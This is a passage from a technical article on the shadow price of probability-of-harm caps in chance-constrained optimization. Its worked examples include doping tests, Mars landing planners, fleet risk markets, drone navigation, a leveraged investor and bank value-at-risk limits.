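| 16 | 2 | 0.37 | 14.2 | 0.38 |
| 22 | 2.35 | 0.51 | 15.0 | 0.29 |
| 36 | 3 | 0.75 | 11.9 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.95 | 3.7 | 0.04 |

With the cap fixed, the shadow price λ changes with d at the rate (z − d)λ. It therefore rises until d = z, at about 2.3, where it peaks near 15, and then falls. At the peak, the cutoff equals the average reading of doped riders, so the test catches exactly half of them.

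With a weak detector, few doped riders have readings near the cutoff, so lowering it slightly catches few more. Improving the detector moves more of their readings close to the cutoff, and each extra false alarm allowed then catches more doped riders. Once the test catches over half of them, further improvement moves their readings well above the cutoff and leaves fewer just below it. At d = 4 the laboratory misses only 5% of doped riders, so allowing more false alarms would catch few more.

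The same improvement in the test can lower the price under one cap and raise it under another. Raising d from 2 to 3 lowers the price from 3.6 to 1.5 under a 5% cap but raises it from 65 to 118 under a 0.1% cap. Two very different tests can also have the same price. Under the 1% cap, λ is 6.2 both at d = 1, where the test catches 9% of doped riders, and at d = 3.65, where it catches 91%.

For normal readings under a fixed cap, the unit-free ratio falls steadily as d rises, even over the range where λ is rising. By this measure, a more able detector depends less on its allowance. If the cap were 1% larger, the detector with d = 1 would gain about 0.67% in power, and the detector with d = 4 about 0.04%.

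In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, the better test has the lower price. They test whether a population's standard deviation is double its supposed value, using five observations and a 1% cap. When the mean is known, the best test measures the spread around that mean and fails to detect the doubling 42% of the time. A test based on the ordinary sample variance, which measures spread around the sample's own average, fails 49% of the time. Applying the ratio rule at each test's cutoff gives prices of about 8.9 for the better test and 9.1 for the worse one.

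Discarding information can also raise or lower the price. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) examines how the normal curve changes when the tester sees each reading only as a whole number. The paper comes from differential privacy, a field that uses the same curves to describe how well an observer could use a published result to tell two datasets apart.

Suppose the doping laboratory rounds its readings down and d is 2. Under the 1% cap, it should raise an alarm at a recorded 3 or more, and at a recorded 2 with probability 0.40. Rounding lowers the test's power from 37% to 30% and raises the price from 14 to 16. The price stays at 16 for every cap between 0.14% and 2.28%, because the laboratory would use any increase in the cap within that range to flag more of the riders with a recorded 2. Under a 0.2% cap, therefore, rounding lowers the price from 43 to 16. Tabri proves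 that no processing of the data can raise the power available under a given cap, but processing can raise or lower the price.

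## Spacecraft and vehicle fleets that plan to a failure-probability bound

As NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers approached Mars, ground operators had to decide whether to correct each spacecraft's course before it entered the atmosphere. They checked whether the probability of a safe landing exceeded 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. These thresholds are equivalent to harm-probability caps of 9% and 4%.

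In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (2014), Ono, Pavone and colleagues report these thresholds and argue that future spacecraft should manage such risks on board. The Curiosity rover's descent in 2012 took seven minutes, while a radio signal took 14 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so operators could not have intervened. Engineers could give an onboard planner an arbitrary penalty for failure, but mission stakeholders usually want a bound on the probability of failure. The paper's method searches for the penalty that meets this bound.

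Unlike a doping laboratory, which makes one decision per sample, a lander steers several times during descent and can respond each time to the disturbances so far. Its policy must therefore specify an action for every position at every stage.

### Finding the penalty that meets the cap

Dynamic programming computes such a policy backwards, from the last stage to the first. It needs a total cost that adds up stage by stage, and the probability of at least one failure doesn't add up in this way. Ono and colleagues get around this with Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Let Iₖ equal 1 if the vehicle is somewhere forbidden at stage k, and 0 otherwise. Then

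P(harm) ≤ E[I₁ + I₂ + … + I_N].

A policy that keeps the sum on the right-hand side within δ also keeps the probability of harm within δ, but it leaves some of the allowed risk unused. For the racing driver with a 0.1% risk at each of twenty corners, the sum is 2% and the true probability is 1.98%. When failures are independent and the cap is small, the difference is on the order of δ². It can be larger when failures occur together, because a vehicle that spends three stages inside an obstacle is counted three times. The older method in the fishery example counted violations the same way.

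The next step adds λ to the cost of every forbidden state. Write gₖ for the ordinary cost at stage k and u for the control. The planner computes

J_N(x) = g_N(x) + λI_N(x),

and then, for each earlier stage,

Jₖ(x) = min over u of E[gₖ(x, u) + λIₖ(x) + Jₖ₊₁(next state)].

The starting point carries no penalty. The planner begins at the last stage, where each position has a known cost, and works backward to the start, choosing for each position at each stage the control with the lowest expected total cost. Engineers can run the calculation on the ground and store the policy as a table, which even a slow onboard computer can use.

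A second backward pass computes the risk of that policy. It starts from r_N = I_N and sets rₖ = Iₖ + E[rₖ₊₁], using the controls from the first pass. The value at time step 0, r₀, is the Boole sum for the whole run.

The planner then compares r₀ with δ and adjusts λ. Increasing the penalty λ never raises r₀, so the planner can search for the value at which r₀ crosses δ. It keeps two values of λ, one too low to meet the cap and one high enough, and narrows the interval between them. Ono and colleagues use Brent's method, which combines repeated halving with faster interpolation. When the search stops, the planner returns the policy for the higher value, which always meets the cap.

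Before the search, the planner makes two checks. If the policy for λ = 0 already meets the cap, the shadow price of risk is zero and the planner stops. If even the policy with the smallest possible r₀ exceeds the cap, the planner reports that the problem has no solution.

The method also limits how much cost the returned policy can waste. Its cost exceeds the optimum by at most

λ(δ − r₀),

the multiplier times the slack. Complementary slackness requires this product to be zero, and here its size serves as an error bound. Ono and colleagues tested the bound on 100 simplified Mars landings that a computer could also solve by trying all four million targets. The loss never exceeded the bound, and in 24 cases it was exactly zero.

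### What a 1% risk buys on Mars

In the first set of simulations, a vehicle crosses a grid of 100 by 100 cells in 50 steps while random disturbances push it. With a 10% cap, its planned path runs through a narrow gap between obstacles. With a cap of 1% or 0.1%, the path runs through a wider gap, and with 0.01% it makes a longer detour. Over 100 maps with randomly placed obstacles, tightening the cap from 1% to 0.1% lengthened the average planned path by 5%. Tightening it again to 0.01% added only another 0.5%.

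For one map, the paper compares the cap with the risk that the planner computed and the failure rate in 10,000 simulated runs:

| | 10% cap | 1% cap | 0.1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed risk (Boole sum) | 8.70% | 0.95% | 0.09% |
| Simulated failure rate | 8.05% | 0.81% | 0.06% |

The computed risk is below the cap because the problem is not convex and the search has a tolerance. The simulated failure rate is lower still because the computed risk is an upper bound from Boole's inequality. Under the 0.1% cap, the simulated rate is a rough estimate because it is based on about six failures.

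The Mars landing example uses real terrain from East Margaritifer, mapped at a resolution of one metre. The lander can shift its projected landing point by up to 3,000 metres at the first stage, 20 metres at the second and 6 metres at the third, with a random error after each shift. Steep slopes and rocks are forbidden. The planner minimizes the distance the rover must then drive to visit a set number of science targets.

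| Cap | Computed risk | λ (metres per failure) | Expected drive (metres) | λ × slack (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 725.2 | 637.81 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 0.0160% | 801.0 | 644.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 910.5 | 645.54 | 0.005 |

Under the 1% cap, the lander aims near science target D. Under the 0.1% cap, it aims near target E, where there are fewer obstacles. The switch happens at a risk penalty λ of about 800, where the risk drops abruptly from above 0.1% to well below it. Since no penalty produces a risk of exactly 0.1%, the planner uses a λ just above the jump. This is the same landing problem in which a coin toss between two sites used up the rest of the allowed risk. Leaving that risk unused adds at most 0.67 metres of driving, according to the error bound.

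The gains from taking more risk are small throughout. Compared with the 0.01% cap, the 1% cap makes a failed landing about 100 times as likely and shortens the expected drive by 7.7 metres, or 1.2%. The planner still uses 99% of the risk that the 1% cap allows. At a λ of 725, raising the cap from 1% to 1.01% would save about 7 centimetres. So a binding cap is weak evidence that an optimizer would gain much by exceeding it.

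Most of the 7.7 metres may not be a real saving. In the paper's map of final costs, safe ground costs its driving distance and forbidden ground costs a flat λ. This suggests that a crashed rover is counted as driving zero metres, which lowers the average. If so, about 6.3 of the 7.7 metres come from rovers that never drive, and a rover that lands safely saves only 1.4 metres. Most of the 725-metre penalty would then only offset the roughly 644 metres of driving that a crash avoids. In the two-route example, λ was lower when the reward already deducted the damage from harm. Here the objective would improve when harm occurs, so λ would have to be higher to compensate.

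In either case, λ is the exchange rate between risk and driving distance on this terrain at this cap, not a measure of what the rover is worth. A team that would gladly drive an extra kilometre to avoid losing a rover should want a tighter cap than 1%.

The Moon landing also limits travel time. Slow trajectories can reach the Moon at a steeper angle, which shrinks the area where the lander may come down. With a 10% cap on failure and at most 10 days of travel, the best arrival angle is 40 degrees and the expected drive is 676.5 metres. With 100 days, the lander can arrive at 73 degrees, and the expected drive falls to 648.5 metres. The planner enforces the time limit by deleting trajectories that take too long, so it produces a shadow price only for risk. For time, the two cases give only an average, 28 metres less driving for 90 extra days.

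### When the price determines the risk

The jump between targets D and E raises the question of when a price can lead to a plan that uses all of the permitted risk. *Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control via Path Integral and Finite Difference Methods* (Patil, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to compute the best policy for a given penalty, but leaves the exact link between the penalty and the permitted risk to future work. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, 2025) provides that link for a class of robots that move continuously under random disturbances.

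Both works avoid Boole's inequality by ending each run at the first failure. A run then ends either inside the safe region or on its boundary, and the planner applies the penalty once if it ends on the boundary. Costs also stop accumulating at the first failure, so a failed run leaves out any costs the robot would have incurred later.

Patil's theorem has three assumptions. The disturbances must act through the same channels as the controls, and the objective must weight control effort less in directions where the noise is stronger. Some policy must have a failure probability strictly below the cap. The failure probability of the best policy must change continuously as the penalty on failure changes. Under these assumptions there is no duality gap, and if the optimal multiplier is positive, the optimal policy's failure probability equals the cap.

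The third assumption rules out a jump like the one on Mars. Patil conjectures that it holds under mild conditions and leaves the proof to future work, but for these robots it follows from the dissertation's formula for estimating risk. The formula weights each simulated path of an uncontrolled robot by e^(−S/c), where S is the path's total cost, including the penalty λ if the path fails. The constant c comes from the first assumption and grows with the noise and with the cost of control. The failure probability under the best policy is the failing paths' share of the total weight.

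Raising the penalty by λ multiplies the weight of every failing path by e^(−λ/c) and leaves the safe paths alone. If P₀ is the failure probability at a price of zero, then the failure probability P at price λ satisfies

P/(1 − P) = [P₀/(1 − P₀)] · e^(−λ/c).

This is continuous in λ. Setting P equal to the cap gives the shadow price for any δ below P₀:

λ = c · ln[P₀(1 − δ) / ((1 − P₀)δ)].

Suppose a robot with no penalty would fail half the time. The shadow price is 4.6c under a 1% cap, 6.9c under a 0.1% cap and 9.2c under a 0.01% cap. Each tenfold tightening adds about 2.3c, whereas in the doping test with d = 2, tightening from 1% to 0.1% multiplied the price by more than four.

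### A market for risk

Vehicles in a fleet can share a single bound on the probability of failure. In *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, Ono and Williams (2009) treat permitted risk as a good that vehicles buy from a common supply. They start with a single racing driver who has to divide a permitted crash probability along the track. Driving close to the wall saves more time at a corner than on a straight, so the driver should take most of the risk at the corner. Their method, Market-based Iterative Risk Allocation, applies the same reasoning to several vehicles.

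Suppose that the loss of any vehicle counts as mission failure. By Boole's inequality, the fleet meets its cap δ if the vehicles' separate caps δ₁, …, δₙ add up to at most δ. With Vᵢ(δᵢ) for the best reward that vehicle i can earn under its own cap, the fleet's problem is to

maximize V₁(δ₁) + … + Vₙ(δₙ) subject to δ₁ + … + δₙ ≤ δ.

The Lagrangian is

L = [V₁(δ₁) − λδ₁] + … + [Vₙ(δₙ) − λδₙ] + λδ.

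Each bracket involves only one vehicle. Given λ, every vehicle can therefore choose its own risk by maximizing its reward minus what it pays for risk. If it takes some risk and could take slightly more or less, the slope of its bracket must be zero:

Vᵢ′(δᵢ) = λ.

All such vehicles face the same λ, so the last unit of risk is worth the same to each of them. If it were worth 10 to one vehicle and 4 to another, moving a small amount of risk from the second to the first would gain 6 per unit without changing the total risk. A vehicle whose first unit of risk is worth less than λ takes no risk, so the equality doesn't apply to it.

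To find the price, a central module sends each vehicle a value of λ, and each vehicle replies with its demand, the amount of risk it would take at that price. The module raises the price if total demand exceeds the supply δ and lowers it if total demand is below δ. Economists call this process tâtonnement. If total demand is below δ even at a price of zero, the price is zero. The vehicles send only their demands, so the central module doesn't have to know how each one plans.

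The process works smoothly if each vehicle's demand falls steadily as the price rises. In *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, Ono and Williams (2009) prove that the necessary curvature holds when motion is linear, costs are convex and disturbances are normally distributed. Under these conditions, a vehicle can average two plans by steering halfway between them instead of choosing one at random. A lander choosing between targets D and E can't do this, because the ground halfway between them may be covered in rocks.

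The test case is a forest fire. A tanker drops water while a reconnaissance aircraft watches, and the probability of losing either may not exceed 0.1%. Both do better at low altitude, but the objective penalizes altitude 100 times as heavily for the tanker. In the optimal plan, the tanker takes 99.2% of the total risk. It takes nearly all of this risk at the two time steps when it is above the fire, and climbs as fast as it can afterwards.

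The split is this uneven because both aircraft face the same shadow price of risk. If altitude errors are normally distributed, flying slightly lower raises the probability of a crash in proportion to the error's probability density at ground level. The tanker gains 100 times as much from flying lower, so its density there must be 100 times that of the reconnaissance aircraft. If each aircraft divides its risk equally between the two time steps above the fire, the tanker flies about 3.3 standard deviations above the ground and the reconnaissance aircraft about 4.5. The reconnaissance aircraft then takes about 0.75% of the total risk, close to the 0.8% in the simulation.

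Both aircraft have the same shadow price, although one takes over 100 times as much risk as the other, so the price can't show which aircraft uses more of the shared risk cap. Operators of a crewed fleet might also reject this allocation, because the method doesn't ensure that the risks are equal or fair.

Ono and Williams compared three ways of finding the allocation. The first planned for all vehicles centrally, the second raised or lowered the price in proportion to the excess demand, and the third set the price with Brent's method. The table gives average times in seconds over ten runs with randomly generated constraints.

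| Method | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | 8 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planning | 13.9 | 63.8 | 318.5 |
| Market, proportional price changes | 80.6 | 540.5 | 797.8 |
| Market, Brent's method | 6.4 | 18.1 | 37.5 |

When a fleet grows from two vehicles to eight, central planning takes 23 times as long, and the market with Brent's method takes about six times as long. The market slows down because every round must wait for the slowest vehicle to compute its demand. These times exclude communication delays, which could matter for vehicles that are far apart. In *Decentralized chance-constrained finite-horizon*, Williams and Ono (2010) report that setting the price typically takes less than 0.1% of the total computation. They also show that the market reaches exactly the same optimum as central planning.

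### Drones that share a risk score

*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) applies market-based risk allocation to robots that navigate using camera images. A neural network learns to estimate the distance and risk between pairs of places, and the planner builds a map of waypoints from these estimates. It then looks for short paths that avoid collisions between robots and keep their total risk within a shared budget. Earlier methods deleted every risky link from the map, which can make a mission impossible even when its total risk would be acceptable.

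Risk in the paper is a score that accumulates along a path. Each position within a set distance of an obstacle in the paper's environments adds between 0 and 2 points, and positions farther away add none. One of the compared planners reaches a total of 20.20 in an illustrated case, which is above 1, so the score can't be a probability. The shadow price of risk is measured in path length per point.

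The planner first finds the safest and the shortest path for each robot. If the combined risk of the safest paths exceeds the risk budget, it abandons that branch of the search. If the combined risk of the shortest paths fits within the budget, every robot takes its shortest path and the shadow price of risk is zero. Otherwise, the planner searches for a positive shadow price. It starts with an interval from 0 to 1 and doubles the upper end until the total risk falls below the budget. It then tries the midpoint and keeps the half of the interval that should contain the right price.

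At each price, a robot compares its current share of the budget with one slightly larger and one slightly smaller, and picks the one with the lowest total of path length and payment for risk. The search stops after at most 20 rounds and returns the best allocation it found within the budget. Because paths on a map of waypoints change in jumps and each robot tries only three shares, Parimi and Williams can't guarantee that the result is optimal. The search can also fail to find a solution when one exists.

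They tested this method and a simpler one, which moves spare risk to robots that can't find a path, on 1,500 problems with five or ten robots. For each problem, they set the 0% budget at the lowest total risk that standard planning could achieve, so a 0% budget can still allow a good deal of risk. They set the 100% budget at the risk of the shortest paths.

Both methods succeeded almost every time once the budget was slightly above the minimum. At the minimum, the simpler method's success rate fell to 74% on a flat map and 76% in the visual environments, while the market method succeeded more often. In one visual example, the market method's paths averaged 15 steps at the 0% budget and 10.5 at the 25% budget. On easy problems, a larger budget made little difference because the shortest paths already avoided the obstacles.

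The Lagrangian baseline in these tests uses a fixed multiplier. It adds distance and risk with a weight learned during training, and the weight stays the same whatever the budget. The baseline struggled or failed completely at tight budgets, and didn't shorten its paths when the budget grew. Part of this follows from the scoring, since a run that exceeded its budget counted as a failure, but a planner with a fixed multiplier also can't respond to a change in the cap. When the planner instead gave every robot a fixed, equal share of the budget, it did even worse, solving none of the problems in that comparison because some robots always needed more.

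Parimi and Williams also flew small drones with the planner, in simulation and in a motion-capture arena, and the drones followed their paths without colliding. But the budget limits only the predicted score, which is distorted by errors in the learned estimates. To turn the budget into a cap on the probability of harm, engineers would have to calibrate the scores against real failure rates or account for the uncertainty in the estimates.

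## An investor who must repay a loan: when the multiplier is zero or cannot be found

The planners for spacecraft and fleets searched for a multiplier that would bring risk within its cap. Such a search can return zero even when the requirement makes the best achievable result much worse, or it can keep raising the multiplier without end. Andrieu and colleagues give a small example of each.

In the first, an investor borrows 1 unit of money at 15% interest. She puts an amount u into a safe asset that pays 20% and an amount v into a risky asset with an average return of 40%, and consumes the rest. Consuming x gives her a satisfaction of 2x − x²/2. The risky return ranges from −260% to 340%, so she can lose more than she put in, as with a leveraged bet. She maximizes

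R = satisfaction from consumption + 1.2u + 1.4v,

subject to having at least 1.15 at the end, with probability at least π. The harm is a failure to repay, and the cap δ is 1 − π.

With no repayment requirement, she would put 0.4 into the risky asset and consume 0.6, for a reward of 1.58, but she could repay only 11% of the time. At π = 0.24, she puts 0.504 into the risky asset and nothing into the safe one, and she defaults 76% of the time, the most allowed. The multiplier is 0.088, so allowing one more percentage point of default would add about 0.0009 to her reward.

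Andrieu and colleagues plot the optimal cost, −V, against π. The curve is convex up to about π = 0.57. By then the investor has all her money in the risky asset and consumes nothing. To repay more reliably, she has to move money into the safe asset, and the curve becomes concave. Above about π = 0.65, the curve is flat, and she holds only the safe asset, investing 0.958, which grows to exactly 1.15.

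### A price of zero for a costly requirement

On the flat part, the investor always repays. She uses none of the permitted default risk, so the multiplier is zero by complementary slackness. The requirement still changes her whole plan and cuts her reward from 1.58 to 1.232.

Andrieu and colleagues therefore call a constraint "active" if removing it would change the solution, and "saturated" if the solution meets it with equality. A binding cap is saturated. On the flat part, the repayment requirement is active but not saturated.

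To see why a slightly looser cap doesn't help her, take π = 0.8. The risky asset returns at least −64% with probability 0.8, so each unit in it counts for only 0.36 toward the debt, while each unit in the safe asset counts for 1.2. The requirement becomes

1.2u + 0.36v ≥ 1.15.

Replacing one unit of the safe asset would take more than three units of the risky one. A small change in π does not alter the 0.36 enough to make the swap worthwhile.

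The requirement still has a shadow price, but it applies to the size of the debt. If she owed 1.16 instead of 1.15, her reward would fall by about 0.006, which is a shadow price of 0.63 per unit owed. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) interprets a multiplier as a measure of "how hard it is to satisfy the constraint". That interpretation fails here because the requirement reduces her reward by 22% even though its multiplier is zero.

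### Tossing a coin between two plans

The earlier proof that a cap binds whenever a looser one would earn more relied on mixing policies, and this investor picks a single plan. Suppose she can toss a coin. With these figures, the best mix combines the safe plan with one that puts 0.743 into the risky asset and consumes the rest. The risky plan earns 1.521 and defaults 54.6% of the time. The price of default is the slope of the line between the two plans:

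λ = (1.521 − 1.232)/0.546 ≈ 0.53.

| π | Best single plan | Reward | Slope of V | Reward with coin | Price with coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.50 risky | 1.575 | 0.09 | 1.575 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 risky | 1.491 | 0.79 | 1.497 | 0.53 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 risky, 0.59 safe | 1.282 | 2.18 | 1.444 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 safe | 1.232 | 0 | 1.338 | 0.53 |

If she could randomize between plans, at π = 0.8 she would choose the risky plan 37% of the time, and the shadow price would be 0.53 instead of zero. At π = 0.6, randomizing lowers the shadow price from 2.18 to 0.53. So when she can't randomize, the slope of V can be far above or far below the shadow price that applies when she can.

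Andrieu and colleagues keep to levels below 0.57 to guarantee a saddle point, meaning a plan and a multiplier that are each optimal given the other, but by their own figures the limit should be lower. At π = 0.5 the slope of V is 0.79. If we subtract 0.79 per unit of default probability from the investor's objective, the best single plan at that level is worth 1.491 − 0.79 × 0.5, or about 1.10, while the safe plan is still worth 1.232, so she would switch to the safe plan. The slope of V leads her to the right plan only up to about π = 0.45. Between 0.45 and 0.57, a method that searches only among nearby plans can still find the solution.

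### Dual ascent and the plan that doesn't move

Andrieu and colleagues search for the plan and the price together, using the Arrow–Hurwicz algorithm, a form of dual ascent. Each round has two steps:

- change the plan u slightly in the direction that increases R − λP(harm), by adding ε[R′(u) − λP′(u)];
- raise λ if the harm probability exceeds the cap and lower it otherwise, by adding ρ[P(u) − δ], but never let it fall below zero.

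The step sizes ε and ρ shrink over time. The fleet's market for risk adjusted its price in the same way, but each vehicle worked out its best plan at every price, whereas here the plan takes only one small step per round.

In the second example, a plan is a single number u. The reward is −(u − 1)²/2, so the ideal plan is u = 1. Harm occurs if u exceeds an uncertain threshold, which is normally distributed with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.1. The cap is 30%. The solution is u = −2.052, where the harm probability is exactly 30%, and the multiplier λ is 0.878.

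Suppose the algorithm starts at u = 1, a natural choice because it is the best plan without the cap. This plan is 30 standard deviations above the average threshold, so harm is practically certain. A small change in u would hardly change the harm probability, whose slope there is 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁹⁵. The penalty's gradient is λ times that slope, which is effectively zero. The harm probability exceeds the cap by 0.7, so λ rises in every round, but it would have to reach roughly 10¹⁹² to move the plan by 0.001.

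λ rises because the plan does not change. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that for a fixed policy, the exact solution to the dual problem sets the multiplier to zero if the policy's average cost is under budget and to the largest allowed value if it is over. This holds even when the cost estimates are perfect.

A more powerful search at each λ would fix the stuck plan but wouldn't lead to λ = 0.878. At that value, u = 1 is better than the solution, because R − λP is −0.88 at u = 1 and −4.92 at u = −2.052. An optimizer that found the best plan at every λ would choose u = 1 whenever λ was below about 5.24 and a plan near −2.19 whenever it was above. The multiplier would hover around 5.24 while the plan switched between the two, with u = 1 in about 28% of rounds. This mix is also the best coin toss under the 30% cap. The slope of V is 0.878 for single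 plans, and the shadow price is 5.24 when mixing is possible. The stuck algorithm's final multiplier depends only on when someone stops it.

### A spacecraft with an unreliable engine

A multiplier can also keep growing because no plan meets the cap. In *Low-thrust Interplanetary Trajectories with Missed Thrust Events*, Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2025) apply the same algorithm to a 1,000-kilogram spacecraft whose engine may cut out temporarily during a 470-day trip. They minimize fuel use while requiring the craft to reach its target with at least a given probability.

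At a required probability of 55% the multiplier is zero, because the engine works throughout on 58.7% of trips and the craft always reaches its target on those. From 75% to 95% the multiplier is between 321 and 325 kilograms of fuel per unit of probability. Most of this corrects for the objective counting fuel only on trips that reach the target. A trip without a failure burns about 320 kilograms, so a failed trip appears to save that much fuel, just as a crashed rover appeared to save driving distance. Above about 96% the multiplier climbs much faster.

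At the 99.5% and 99.9% levels, λ was still rising after 100,000 rounds, which take about two and a half days of computing. The resulting plans reached the target with probabilities of 99.3% and 99.6%. Carpentier and colleagues can't say whether 99.9% is achievable. If it is, λ may be converging to a large finite value; otherwise there is no such value to find. The runs that settled were an easy test because the algorithm started at 325 kilograms, close to the answer for every level from 75% to 95%.

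An extreme multiplier is therefore not evidence about the pressure on a cap until someone has checked whether the plan meets the cap, whether the algorithm has converged, and whether there is a duality gap. The stuck plan at u = 1 fails the first check because its harm probability is 100% and the cap is 30%. Restarting from several plans can expose poor convergence. For example, starting near −2.05 gives λ = 0.878. Comparing the plan's reward with the dual bound reveals a gap. For the loan at π = 0.8, the reward is 1.232 and the bound is 1.338.

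When the multiplier is zero, solving the problem again under a much looser cap also helps. For the loan, lowering π from 0.8 to 0.24 raises the reward by more than a quarter. *A stochastic approximation method for approximating the efficient frontier* (2018) traces the whole trade-off curve between cost and risk, which would show that a flat stretch is only part of the curve.

### Remedies and what they assume

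Andrieu and colleagues smooth the jump in the harm indicator with a ramp of width r. This biases the gradient estimate by an amount proportional to r², but narrowing the ramp leaves fewer useful samples, so the variance grows like 1/r. With the best choice of r for N samples, the mean squared error shrinks like N^(−4/5), a little slower than the 1/N of an ordinary average.

Their other method, comparing nearby plans, performs about equally well on the loan at π = 0.24. Both methods assume that the probability changes smoothly with the plan, which fails where the investor holds only the safe asset. Neither method helps with a start at u = 1, where the threshold is about 3 units away and a ramp narrower than about 2.5 would register nothing.

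If the distribution is known, one can sometimes rewrite the constraint. *On the Convexity of Level-sets of Probability Functions* (2021) points out that a probability can't in general be a concave function of the plan, but a transformation of it may be. For a normal threshold, the logarithm of the probability of safety is concave, as Andrieu and colleagues note. Using the logarithm removes the trap in the second example. Its slope at u = 1 is about −300, so even a small multiplier pushes the plan back toward safety. The new multiplier is 0.61 per unit of log probability, and dividing it by the required probability of 0.7 gives back the original multiplier, 0.878.

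This remedy depends on the family of distributions. *Convexity of chance constraints for elliptical and skewed distributions with copula structures* (2025) extends such results to a wider family, where the set of permitted plans becomes convex once the required probability is high enough. V need not be concave even when that set is convex. The investor's permitted plans form a convex set at every π, but her best-value curve still has a flat stretch.

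Augmented Lagrangians add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, multiplied by a constant c. If the cap in the second example were 60% instead of 30%, the solution would be u = −1.975 with λ = 0.77. That point is a local minimum of R − λP, so the plan's uphill steps lead away from it. Setting c above about 0.44 turns the point into a local maximum that the algorithm can reach.

In *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain that a large enough c does this for every strict, regular solution, provided the functions are twice differentiable. They also show that the method damps the oscillations of ordinary dual ascent, which matter most where even a brief violation is dangerous. But the guarantee holds only when the method starts near a solution. At u = 1 the extra penalty is also multiplied by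 a slope of 10⁻¹⁹⁵, so the plan still doesn't move.

The squared penalty also makes sampling harder because the square of an average isn't the average of the squares, which is why Andrieu and colleagues set the method aside. *AL-CoLe* (2025) proves that augmented Lagrangians can close the duality gap in non-convex problems under certain assumptions, but notes that the best multiplier may exist only as a limit. Then λ can grow forever even though the algorithm is working correctly.

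Randomization closes the duality gap, as the coin did for the loan, and it can also help with gradients. When a policy chooses its actions at random, the probabilities of those actions change smoothly with its settings, even though each run is either safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues use this to derive a gradient for the probability that a whole run stays safe. The policy must still try some safe actions, because choices close to u = 1 would all end in harm. With randomization, the cap holds only on average, as on the two routes. At π = 0.8, the investor's lender would have only a 45% chance of repayment whenever the coin lands on the risky plan.

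## Bank trading desks under a value-at-risk limit

Banks hold their own traders to a rule much like the investor's repayment requirement. A value-at-risk limit names a dollar amount L and a small probability α, and requires that

P(loss > L) ≤ α.

A value-at-risk limit is a chance constraint with α in place of δ. The harm is a loss of more than L over a set period, often one day, where L is a loss threshold and not the Lagrangian. All losses above L count equally, regardless of size. A position's value at risk is the smallest threshold that its losses exceed with probability at most α, so a trading desk complies if its value at risk is no more than L.

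### The largest position within the limit

Suppose a trader holds a position worth w dollars. Its daily return is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which traders call its volatility. She loses more than L when the return falls below −L/w, which happens with probability Φ((−L/w − μ)/σ). Let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. Setting the loss probability equal to α gives the largest position she may hold:

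w = L/(zσ − μ),

provided that zσ is greater than μ. If μ is positive, every extra dollar in the position raises her expected gain, so she takes the largest position and the cap binds. Her best expected gain is

V = μL/(zσ − μ).

The limit has two prices, one for each of its numbers. An extra dollar of L is worth μ/(zσ − μ). As α rises, z falls at the rate 1/φ(z), where φ is the normal density, so the price of α is

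λ = μσL / [(zσ − μ)²φ(z)].

Take an average return of 0.05% a day, a volatility of 1% and an L of $10 million.

| Cap α | Largest position | Expected gain per day | λ per percentage point | λα/V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $627 million | $313,500 | $19,100 | 0.30 |
| 2% | $499 million | $249,500 | $25,700 | 0.21 |
| 1% | $439 million | $219,700 | $36,200 | 0.16 |
| 0.1% | $329 million | $164,500 | $160,700 | 0.10 |

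Loosening the cap from 1% to 2% adds about $30,000 a day to the expected gain, less than the $36,000 that the shadow price at 1% implies. The shadow price of L is about 2.2 cents per dollar at the 1% cap, and it holds for changes of any size because the position and the expected gain are both proportional to L.

The unit-free ratio λα/V falls here as the cap tightens, whereas it rose in the doping test. It falls even though λ rises more than eightfold from the first row to the last. Making the cap fifty times as tight cuts the position by only about half, because z rises from 1.64 to 3.09.

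If the desk instead has a trader whose positions earn twice as much on average with the same volatility, λ under the 1% cap roughly doubles to $75,700 per percentage point, but the largest position she can take is only 2% bigger and the ratio stays at about 0.17. When the average daily return is small compared with volatility, the ratio is close to α/[zφ(z)], which depends only on the cap, so it can't be used to distinguish a good trader from a mediocre one. λ alone can't be used for this either, because it also doubles whenever L does.

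These shadow prices assume that the limit applies to the position the trader holds each day. If it applied only on average across days, she could hold $100 billion on a randomly chosen 2.1% of days and nothing on the rest. She would lose more than $10 million on 1% of all days, as permitted, and her expected gain would be about $1 million a day. That gain would grow without bound as the position grew, so V would be infinite and the cap would have no finite shadow price.

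### The price of adding one contract

A real desk holds many different contracts. Eisenberg's *The marginal price of risk with a VaR constraint* considers a manager who maximizes the firm's expected value under a value-at-risk limit. The marginal price of risk is a contract's expected payoff, or its expected payoff given that the firm's value is exactly at the floor. The result requires a continuous distribution and well-defined expectations. It does not require finite variance, so it also covers the heavy-tailed distributions that analysts fit to stock and commodity returns.

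In the example above, one more dollar in the position is expected to earn 0.05 cents on an average day and to lose 2.28 cents on a day when the desk loses exactly $10 million. The second figure is how much of L the dollar uses. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the price of L, 2.2 cents per dollar. A contract that pays out on days when the desk loses $10 million frees up part of the limit, so the manager may want it even if it loses a little money on average.

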